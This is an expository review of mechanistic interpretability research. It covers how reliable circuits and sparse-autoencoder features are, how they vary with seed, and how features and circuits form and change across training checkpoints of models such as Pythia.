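### What a faithful circuit establishes

Passing experimental tests shows that a circuit's parts matter to the behaviour and together reproduce most of it, for the model, checkpoint and inputs tested.

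All three qualifications matter in practice. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that push against the right name, whereas the comparable heads Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia push against the wrong one. At other checkpoints of the same run, different heads may do the same job. As for inputs, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which the circuits for individual IOI prompts fell into families according to the wording, and other work in which the IOI circuit failed on harmless variations of the task.

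A circuit that passes can still be incomplete. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over. As a stricter test, they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then compared the two. The two performed similarly when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The full model could evidently use components outside the circuit to compensate.

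Wang and colleagues' analysis correctly predicted how the model would respond to new inputs. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives something away, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

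### Plausible features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and, as a control, on versions of the same models that had learned nothing. For some of these versions, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. Another was Pythia's own checkpoint from step 0. As a lower baseline, they also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's vector.

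A language model then described a random sample of 100 features from each autoencoder, and another test scored the descriptions. The noise condition scored close to chance. In the larger models, features from random transformers scored about as well as features from trained ones, but the gap was wider in the smallest model.

A network with random weights still passes on much of the structure in its input. The word "lion" always enters as the same vector, and multiplying that vector by random weights gives another consistent vector, so an autoencoder can find a "lion" feature in a network that has learned nothing about lions. Heap and colleagues tested this by measuring how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few.

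*Automated Interpretability Metrics* thus criticizes the scores, and Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models. They mention earlier work on chess, where autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, turned the same kind of control on the autoencoder itself. They kept the language model trained, mainly Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and fixed part of the autoencoder at random values or held it close to them. These crippled autoencoders did nearly as well as normal ones:

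| Measure | Random parts | Fully trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

No one has a list of the true features in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. The recovered directions were almost all among the most frequent.

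Better static tests can fix most of this. Researchers can randomise the weights of any model they have, freeze part of any autoencoder, and check whether a feature responds to more than one word. The step-0 checkpoint is a convenient control, but Heap and colleagues obtained the same result without it. Neither study requires knowing how the model trained.

### Dictionaries that change with the seed

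If a model had one true set of features, two autoencoders trained on it should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M. They trained two autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They then paired features across the two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the features' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

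The two runs shared 42% of their features. With a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Across nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features still had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. An older design that penalizes active features was more stable. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations but should not be treated as a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

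These experiments vary the autoencoder's seed but use the same language model in every run, so the language model's training history cannot explain why the dictionaries differ.

Gerasimov and colleagues found much of the explanation in the frozen model. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, though they compared only one half of the autoencoder and used smaller dictionaries than Paulo and Belrose. Most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to punctuation or word fragments. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to account for this lower activity, but removing the unstable ones still damaged the model's predictions much less.

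Although the unstable features did not match individually across runs, together they covered much the same region of the activation space. Similarly, many sets of coordinates for a hidden layer in the linear network fitted the same function. Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled features from many runs, kept those that recurred most, and used them to initialize a new autoencoder. It was more stable than a standard autoencoder and reconstructed the activations about as well. This is a success for static analysis, although a feature's recurrence in 96 dictionaries does not prove that the model uses it.

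### Many circuits for one behaviour

Circuits are not always unique either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logic in several ways, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

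Méloux and colleagues removed every possible combination of parts and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations of what its neurons were doing, for a total of 45,543. They also tried the opposite approach, first proposing an algorithm and then looking for neurons that responded to interventions as its steps would. Both algorithms they tested fitted perfectly, in 159 different placements altogether. These numbers grew quickly with network size. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced them, but no network in the main size experiment had just one circuit interpretation.

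Méloux and colleagues offer two replies to their own criticism of these methods. The first is that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control a model, even if it has rivals. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but give the same predictions. The second is to adopt a stricter test, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify every part it leaves out. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the rival explanations to one.

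Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, returned to the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small and ran 15,840 combinations of settings from published tools, varying the kind of ablation, the corrupted prompt and the performance measure, among other things. About half produced a circuit. Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, giving the part of the model responsible for the behaviour and how widely the computation was spread. The statements from two analyses disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late ones. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges.

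Bayat Makou and colleagues reached the more reassuring conclusion that a search algorithm picks one of many interchangeable circuits, and that the differences between them are an accident of the search. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task of copying a repeated sequence, using rare words for some circuits and common words for others. The circuits looked different, but each worked on the other groups of words. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the tests found separate mechanisms in those models.

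Mahale disputes that this explains the IOI results, because the IOI circuits agreed barely more than chance on which sentences they got right. But a third of those circuits had only ten edges, and accuracy ranged from about 51% for small circuits to 95% for large ones. Circuits that work about half the time are poor candidates for the mechanism, and a researcher who required 80% of the model's performance would probably have rejected many of them. In the larger Pythia models, the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found retained 79% to 99% of the accuracy. When Mahale held circuit size fixed, the rate of disagreement fell to 27%, compared with 42% for random circuits of the same size. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, though 27% is still high for something a regulator might rely on.

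Most of the remedies are static. An analyst can repeat the search, keep the edges that recur, test each circuit on the others' inputs, and report how much the result depends on the settings. Training history could show which of several redundant circuits formed first, but not which of them the finished model relies on. The analyst's choice of settings would matter just as much at an earlier checkpoint.

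### Organisation that the output does not reveal

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar and colleagues compared networks found by open-ended evolutionary search with networks trained by gradient descent. The networks produce the same output but differ greatly in their internal representations. Kumar and colleagues propose that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured" representations, in which the network handles one idea in several disconnected places, and "entangled" ones, in which functions that should be independent interfere.

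If that is true of language models, a circuit found with one set of prompts may be only a fragment of how the model handles a concept. In static experiments, researchers can look for the other fragments by repeating the search with different prompts and checking whether changing one function disturbs another. They can compare two finished networks in the same way. To find out whether gradient descent causes the fracturing, they would have to train more networks under different conditions.

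Lampinen and colleagues reported a related bias in 2024. Networks tend to represent a feature more strongly if it is simple or was learned early, even when they have learned other features just as well. This is a problem for any method that looks for what explains most of the variance, as sparse autoencoders do. A complex feature that the model learned late could be essential to a task but account for little of the variance. Ablation partly solves this because it measures a feature's effect on the output regardless of its share of the variance, but researchers have to suspect that a feature exists before they can remove it. The final weights alone also can't show whether a feature dominates because it was simple or because the network learned it first. To separate the two, researchers have to train networks that learn the harder feature first.

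## The same measurement repeated at many checkpoints

The simplest way to study development is to apply a static method to every checkpoint and plot the results alongside the model's performance.

In *LensLapse*, Okada, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) present a browser tool that applies the logit lens to many checkpoints of a model. The logit lens converts the vector at any layer into token scores as if it came from the last layer. They ran 38 checkpoints of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model on "The capital of Japan is the city of". In the last layer, "Tokyo" had almost no probability until about step 1,000 and became the top prediction at step 8,000. It was then not the top prediction for most of steps 12,000 to 56,000. Its probability reached a low of 3.0% at step 32,000 and ended at 8.2%. "Tokyo" came first at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints, so a single checkpoint could easily have given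 the wrong idea of what the model learned.

### Circuits across Pythia's training

Tigges and colleagues did the same with circuits. They searched for circuits at every checkpoint of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using their 80% threshold. For the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters they measured only behaviour, because circuit searches would have cost too much. They used four tasks that small models can learn:

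| Task | Example | What the model should prefer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | John and Mary | "Mary" over "John" |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" over "she" |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | 33 to 99 over 00 to 32 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" over "is" |

All but the smallest model ended with about the same performance on each task. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn faster. On IOI, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, and the two largest learned about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model.

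Tigges and colleagues scored how strongly each head in the circuits behaved like one of four known types. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Successor heads, which raise the score of "Friday" after "Thursday" and help with the greater-than task, appeared around the same time. Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on IOI. These times hardly depended on model size, so the time the heads take to form may limit how fast even a large model learns the task.

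Some heads lost their roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion, around step 14,000. The main successor head lost its role late in training, just as a head in the last layer took it over. Performance stayed steady through these changes.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit of the finished 160-million-parameter model. It has much the same three steps as the circuit in GPT-2 small, except that copy-suppression heads help in the last one by lowering the score of "John". They then measured how much each step mattered at earlier checkpoints:

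importance = effect of ablating the heads in that step / effect of ablating all heads that could play the same part

For example, suppose that ablating the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers lowers the logit difference by 1.2, and ablating all the earlier heads' input to the name movers lowers it by 2.0. The S-inhibition heads then have an importance of 60%. Once the circuit had formed, these ratios stayed fairly level, even when individual heads changed roles. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. The larger models also scored highly, though their circuits, unlike the 160-million-parameter model's, included duplicate-token heads.

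These results support static claims about the algorithm but undermine claims about individual heads. Someone who analyses the finished model and concludes that it finds "Mary" by detecting and suppressing the repeated name is probably right about most of the training run. But the name mover that dropped out at 30 billion tokens had filled that role for less than a tenth of training. Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm's stability only on IOI, and expect that harder tasks with more possible solutions could behave differently.

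Other researchers have since seen heads change roles in other models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) follows three models with about a billion parameters and reports that some of the strongest early induction heads stopped doing almost any induction, though the models could still do it. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a model learned subject-verb agreement early, and a head in layer 13 later replaced one in layer 15 as the main carrier of the subject's number. Neurons that had worked through the old head gradually switched to the new one, so the model reorganised the circuit as well as replacing the head.

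### What models learn first

Researchers can also repeat a very basic measurement, the loss on a single token. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) did this for each of a million tokens of unseen text. They trained five models with the GPT-2 small architecture, each with its own seed and data order, and saved 222 checkpoints per run.

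After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of completions contained the phrase "of the first". Most sentences were coherent by step 10,000. The models' predictions most resembled plain word frequencies at around step 1,000, and then n-gram models based on two, three, four and five tokens, in that order.

Chang and colleagues also computed an age of acquisition for every token, the point where a smoothed loss curve gets halfway from chance to its lowest value. They measured loss in bits, so chance for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is about 15.6 bits, and a token whose loss falls to 3.6 bits counts as acquired when its smoothed loss reaches 9.6 bits. A token's frequency alone explained 76% of the variation in age of acquisition, and adding five other properties of the text raised this to only 78%.

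Age of acquisition can mislead for rare continuations. Chang and colleagues examined 122 examples with a very early age of acquisition and a very low five-token probability. In 89% of them, the loss was lowest within the first 1,000 steps and then rose substantially. The models never learned these examples well, but the early dip in loss made it look as if they had.

The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on individual tokens often dropped or rose suddenly, at similar times in all five runs. A token's loss curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than to 99.93% of other tokens' curves. The runs used different data orders and the mixture of text never changed, so neither a particular batch nor a change in the mixture can explain the shared timing. Chang and colleagues conclude that the state of the model or its optimiser made the changes possible, and that models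 can learn some things only after others. The inference is reasonable, but they did not identify any pair of abilities where one depends on the other.

The progression from word frequencies to longer patterns is an example of the distributional simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple statistics of their data before complex ones. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) showed that image classifiers rely first on the means and covariances of their inputs and only later on more complex statistics.

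Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested the idea by editing images of one class, such as aeroplanes, so that the averages and covariances of the pixels matched those of another class, such as birds. People would still see an aeroplane, but after about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the new class, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Later in training, networks relied much less on these statistics. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between two sets of predictions, because the researchers changed the statistics and the network's predictions changed with them.

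Belrose and colleagues proved that n-gram frequencies play the same role for text as means and covariances. If each token is represented as a list of zeros with a single 1, the average of an entry is the frequency of the corresponding token, and the average product of two entries from different positions is the frequency of the corresponding pair of tokens. They then generated two kinds of nonsense text. One matched only the frequencies of single tokens in Pythia's training data, and the other also matched the frequencies of adjacent pairs.

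Pythia's loss on this nonsense reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. The rise is consistent with the model starting to predict real sentences. Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to in-context learning, in which the model picks up the statistics of the nonsense from earlier text in the same sequence. In the largest model, loss on the pair-based text did not decline over the course of a sequence until after step 8,000, which fits their explanation but does not prove it. If they are right, the model uses different computations to reach a low loss early in training and at the end.

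All of these runs raise and lower the learning rate on a fixed schedule, which could make different seeds change at the same time. Belrose and colleagues checked for this by training two small Pythia models with a much longer warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises. The longer warm-up did not consistently change the overall shape of the curves, so the schedule probably does not explain the order in which the models learn n-grams. They did not test whether it explains the sudden changes in individual tokens.

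### How far seeds agree

*PolyPythias*, with its ten seeds at each of five sizes, shows how much of this would recur in another run. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues compared the seeds' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which two models agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. On two science benchmarks, κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The early peak may only mean that all the models gave the same wrong answers. If chance agreement is 25%, a κ of 0.5 means that two models trained from different seeds give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Models with similar accuracy can differ on more than a third of them.

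The timing of learning was more consistent. The team trained probes for seven linguistic properties, including parts of speech and sentiment. In most cases the probes improved quickly until about step 10,000 and then levelled off. The curves for different model sizes had an average correlation of 0.99. Only two of the fifty runs were clear outliers, both from models with 410 million parameters, with sudden spikes in the loss and unusual final accuracy.

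Training runs can form different circuits even when the timing is consistent. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) examines the ten seeds of the 160-million-parameter model on IOI, all of which were 91% to 99% accurate. A single head was enough to carry the answer in two runs, while four runs needed two heads and three needed three. In the last run, the smallest set that the search found had five. The size of the smallest set also changed within runs, in 106 of 161 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints whose accuracy differed by less than two percentage points. This makes it hard to say how concentrated the mechanism is in "Pythia 160M", even at a particular checkpoint.

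### Transitions that averages hide

The two-mode linear network had a visible plateau in its loss because it had only two things to learn. If a network learns hundreds of things in S-shaped steps at different times, the steps add up to a smooth curve.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for these steps by dividing the loss in two ways. They followed each example separately, then split the change in its loss among different directions of movement in the space of weights. To a first approximation,

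change in loss on x ≈ Σ_b ⟨b, ∇L(x)⟩ ⟨b, Δθ⟩

where b is one of the directions, ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss on example x, and Δθ is the change in the weights between two checkpoints. The angle brackets measure how far a vector extends along b. Suppose the weights move by 0.1 along each of two directions, and the gradients along them are −2 and 1.5. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.2, the second raises it by 0.15, and the total falls by only 0.05. The total would conceal most of what happened. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions in which the loss curved most sharply, added a correction for the curvature, and grouped examples whose curves along a direction had similar shapes.

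The researchers tested the method on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by ordinary loss separated the digit positions but not the cases where the model had to carry a one. Carries made up 51% of the purest group, compared with 97% when the researchers split the loss by direction. After the ordinary loss levelled off, more than a third of the groups found by direction still had a breakthrough, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

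In a small model trained on English Wikipedia, the method found groups that shared a grammatical pattern, such as noun phrases that rename the noun before them. These groups are harder to check than the carries in the addition model because no one knows the true list of skills for English. A breakthrough along one direction also depends on how the method divides up the loss. The model's loss on the same example may hardly change at that moment, and the study did not ablate anything to test whether a new mechanism had formed. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the addition model every 20 steps, far more often than any public suite of large models allows.

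In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (2023), Hu, Chen and colleagues looked instead for differences between runs. At each checkpoint they computed 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size and spread. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics. The model assumes that a run moves through a small number of unobserved states, each with its own typical statistics, and they used it to estimate which state each checkpoint was in.

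Networks learning modular addition can memorise the training examples long before they generalise. Forty runs of a transformer on this task, each with a different seed, took several routes. The fastest went directly from the initial state to the final one and had a moderate early drop in the overall size of the weights. Slower runs had a smaller or larger drop and passed through extra states that Hu and colleagues call detours. All 40 runs of a standard image classifier, by contrast, took the same route.

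They then changed the training to test whether the task itself caused the variability. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales activations, and using smaller batches removed the forks in modular addition and made training about 30 times faster. Removing two stabilising components from the image classifier created a fork. The variability therefore came from the training set-up.

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia. Well before their scores fell, the two outlier runs entered one of the states too early and never made the usual next transition. A summary of the states visited could explain which runs ended badly only if it covered at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, so it is of little use as an early warning.

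The states describe the weights as a whole and give no direct information about any one circuit. They may also average over changes in different parts of the network. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, tracked how well recent weight changes predict the next ones in Pythia. They found that attention and MLP weights follow different courses, and that these courses can't be reduced to a single event in the loss.

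### Jumps that come from the metric

Averaging can hide a sudden change, and the choice of metric can make a gradual change look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo raised the problem with metrics in response to reports of "emergent abilities", which seem to appear abruptly as language models get larger. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they argued that many of the jumps come from scoring rules that give credit only for a fully correct answer. They compared models of different sizes, but the argument applies equally to checkpoints.

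Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right:

| Chance of each token | Chance of the whole answer |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

The left column shows steady improvement, but someone who looks only at the right column might conclude that the ability suddenly appeared at about 80%. A pass mark has a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the reported ability as P(Z > τ), where Z is a continuous score and τ is the pass mark. If many examples have scores just below τ, a small improvement moves them all above it.

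Many reported jumps disappear when examined more closely. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a reanalysis that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. The reanalysis covered 1,186 models on six of the benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones.

However, the objection does not apply to every sudden change. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues scored intermediate checkpoints on two knowledge tests using accuracy and two continuous measures, one of them the probability of the correct choice. All three began to improve only once the training loss had fallen below a certain value, so all-or-nothing scoring did not produce the threshold. The change may still have been slow, because the loss can take many steps to pass through the relevant range.

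*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares addition models that differ only in their seeds. The runs still fall into two clusters on a continuous measure based on the worst-predicted token in each answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* follows small models during training and reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous properties of their output, including word length and vocabulary. Researchers therefore have to check in each case whether the metric explains an abrupt change, by plotting a continuous score next to the thresholded one.

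Measurements of a model's internals need the same check. When Tigges and colleagues tested the stability of the IOI algorithm, they counted a head only if it scored above 10% on the test for its type. A head that drifted from 11% to 9% would drop out of the count even though it had barely changed.

### Limits of the design

A method that is unreliable on a finished model is no more reliable when repeated across checkpoints. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies a circuit search to ten checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model. On one multiple-choice task, at the last two checkpoints, ablating a circuit made up of the top 10% of components did no more damage than ablating a random set of the same size. Ablating the circuit did clearly more damage than a random ablation only when it included the top 30%. Tracking the smaller circuits, even at many more checkpoints, would have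 given little information about the mechanism.

Even with a sound method, repeating a measurement across checkpoints gives only correlations in time, and in Pythia all four types of head appear in the same early stretch of training. More seeds may not help much. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues point out in *PolyPythias* that early transitions may happen so consistently across seeds that there is too little variation to link them to the formation of circuits. They suggest that researchers may have to intervene in training to test for a link.

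Widely spaced checkpoints make even the order of events uncertain. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* uses ten checkpoints per model and reports that induction heads appear one or two checkpoints before the corresponding ability. In one of the three models, the heads were already working at the first published checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, so we can't tell from the published checkpoints when they formed or what the model did before it had them.

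The most serious limitation is that researchers choose the measurement by looking at the finished model. Tigges and colleagues first worked out the final IOI circuit, then measured how closely earlier checkpoints matched it, starting only when every type of head was present. High scores are good evidence that the model was already using the same algorithm. But some scores were not far above 50%, so much of the effect came from other heads, whose behavior could have changed without affecting the result. If the model had used a different method before the circuit formed and then stopped using it, these measurements would have missed it.

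## Matching learned features between checkpoints

Tigges and colleagues could follow an attention head through training because a head keeps its place in the network. Features have no fixed place, and two checkpoints may represent the same property along different directions, so researchers have to work out which features, if any, match. Barez and colleagues call this the correspondence problem and say that methods for studying features over time differ mainly in how they solve it.

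### A rotation in two dimensions

Suppose a hidden layer has only two dimensions. At one checkpoint, French text produces the activation (1, 0) and colour words produce (0, 1). By a later checkpoint the whole layer has turned by 60 degrees:

French text: (1, 0) → (0.50, 0.87)
Colour words: (0, 1) → (−0.87, 0.50)

As in the linear network, the output stays the same if the next layer's weights rotate too. But the old French probe, which reads the first coordinate, now gives 0.50 on French text instead of 1, and the old colour probe gives 0.87 instead of 0. A researcher who trusted these probes would wrongly conclude that the model's French feature had weakened by half and that its colour feature now responded to French text.

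If all of a model's feature directions rotate together between checkpoints, a single rotation can undo the change. The standard method, orthogonal Procrustes, finds the rotation W that minimises ‖XW − Y‖, where X and Y hold two models' activations on the same inputs. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used it to compare Pythia models of different sizes. To compare checkpoints, they instead trained an autoencoder on the final 12-billion-parameter model and applied it unchanged to earlier checkpoints. Fewer than 3% of its concepts were active in the first 1,000 steps and more than 99% at the end, but the share fell by 31.8 percentage points from step 20,000 to step 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000 steps. It seems unlikely that the model lost and relearned so much so quickly, and Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the dip may reflect a reorganisation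 of its representations. Their curve therefore reflects both how many of the final concepts the model has learned and how close its coordinates are to their final position.

A single rotation also fails when features move separately, appear or vanish. Most studies therefore match features one by one.

### Separate autoencoders and inherited ones

The simplest approach is to train a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint and match their features. In the example above, matching by direction fails because the two French features have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, but matching by the inputs that activate each feature works because the same passages activate both. However, Paulo and Belrose could match only 42% of features between two autoencoders trained on the same frozen layer, so a feature may lack a match at the next checkpoint because of differences between the autoencoders rather than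 a change in the model.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, reduced this variation by starting each autoencoder from the previous one. Their method, SAE-Track, begins by training an ordinary autoencoder on the first checkpoint's activations, which took 300 million tokens of text for Pythia 410M. They then copied the autoencoder, trained the copy briefly on the next checkpoint's activations (5 million tokens at first, 15 million later), and repeated this to the end of the run. They treated feature 500 in each copy as the continuation of feature 500 in the one before.

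The method relies on activations changing only a little between checkpoints. One step of gradient descent moves an activation vector by at most approximately ηLG, where η is the learning rate, L bounds how fast the activations change with the weights, and G is the size of the largest gradient. But most Pythia checkpoints are a thousand steps apart, which makes the bound a thousand times larger. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real checkpoints do not meet the ideal condition.

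They found that features for single tokens, such as "century", existed from the start, as the results on random networks would suggest, while features for broader concepts formed gradually. In a sample of 256 features, some kept their meaning, some changed it, and others began as noise and became coherent. One feature responded at first to "firm" in any sense, including "hold firm", but by the end mostly to "firm" meaning a company.

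To measure how far a feature has formed, Xu and colleagues took the 25 inputs that activated it most at the end of training and compared them at earlier checkpoints:

progress = average similarity among the 25 activations − average similarity among random activations

The progress measure rose smoothly for most features. It covers only features that exist at the end of training, so it misses any that formed and then disappeared. It is also unreliable when all activations become alike. Early in one GPT-2 run, even random activations had a similarity close to 1, so measured progress fell to almost zero for every feature at once.

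The features' directions kept changing after their meanings had settled, and stabilised only late in training.

Some of this movement could come from retraining the autoencoder. Xu and colleagues also ran the procedure backwards from the final checkpoint and saw the same overall pattern, so early features using up the dictionary's capacity is not the cause. The backward run doesn't show whether feature 500 is the same feature throughout, because it also passes the numbering from each checkpoint to its neighbour. Xu and colleagues warn against strict tracking for this reason and others, and present SAE-Track as a tool for study.

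*Representational drift in a code model* (2026) supports the idea of drift without relying on a dictionary. It tracks the individual neurons that carry each code construct, since neurons, like heads, keep the same position in the network across checkpoints. The set of neurons kept changing even as the model's behaviour settled. For checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, turnover fell from 0.54 above the noise level of 0.16 early in the study's first period to 0.19 above it at the end of that period. In the later period, turnover between checkpoints 50,000 to 100,000 steps apart fell from 0.53 to 0.35 above noise.

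### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder avoids pairing features afterwards by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints at once. Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, for comparing layers as well as models. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, adapted it to checkpoints from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For an input x, the crosscoder adds up evidence from every checkpoint t to get a single list of feature strengths, then reconstructs each checkpoint's activations separately:

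f(x) = σ(Σ_t W_enc^t a^t(x) + b_enc)
â^t(x) = W_dec^t f(x) + b_dec^t

Here a^t(x) is the activation vector at checkpoint t, and â^t(x) is its reconstruction. Each feature has one strength per input, but a separate decoder vector for every checkpoint. Training minimises

Σ_t ‖a^t(x) − â^t(x)‖² + λ Σ_t Σ_i Ω(f_i(x) ‖W_dec,i^t‖)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity loss, in which Ω is a function that grows with its input and λ sets the weight of sparsity. This loss penalizes feature i at each checkpoint according to its strength multiplied by the norm (length) of its decoder vector there. If a feature isn't useful at some checkpoint, a long decoder vector would increase both terms, so training shrinks it towards zero. Researchers therefore read the norm as the feature's strength at that checkpoint.

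Take a feature with these decoder vectors at three checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Decoder vector | Norm | Contribution when f = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | (0.03, 0.04) | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Middle | (0.30, 0.40) | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Late | (0.80, −0.60) | 1.00 | 2.0 |

The feature is almost absent at the early checkpoint and has half its final strength at the middle one. Its direction also turns by 90 degrees between the middle and late checkpoints, which cannot be seen from the norms alone.

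*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) argues for a separate dictionary at each stage because a shared decoder would average away rotation and specialisation. The crosscoder avoids the problem with rotation by giving each checkpoint its own decoder, but specialisation is still a problem because the checkpoints share feature strengths. For example, when the "firm" feature narrows to one meaning, a single crosscoder feature cannot easily be active on "hold firm" early in training and inactive on it later.

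### Features across 32 checkpoints of Pythia

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B, using 32 of the 154 checkpoints. Twenty of these came before step 10,000, and the other twelve covered the rest of training. The largest dictionary had 98,304 features, and the crosscoders reconstructed activations about as well as separate autoencoders did.

Most features followed one of two courses. Some existed in the random network, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times, some abruptly and some gradually. Most of this second group lasted for over 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Only 21 checkpoints (66%) fall at or after step 1,000, so a feature that first appeared at that step and lasted for over 60% of all checkpoints was present in at least 20 of those 21.

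Complex features tended to peak later, but the tendency was weak. A language model rated 100 features for complexity, and the ratings correlated with peak time at 0.309, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

Ge and colleagues also report that most features turned sharply at around step 1,000, so that their directions before and after were nearly perpendicular. The same result would also follow if the features had hardly existed before then. The statistic covers the features that emerged during training, whose decoder vectors were short before step 1,000. The direction of a vector close to zero means little, and two unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular.

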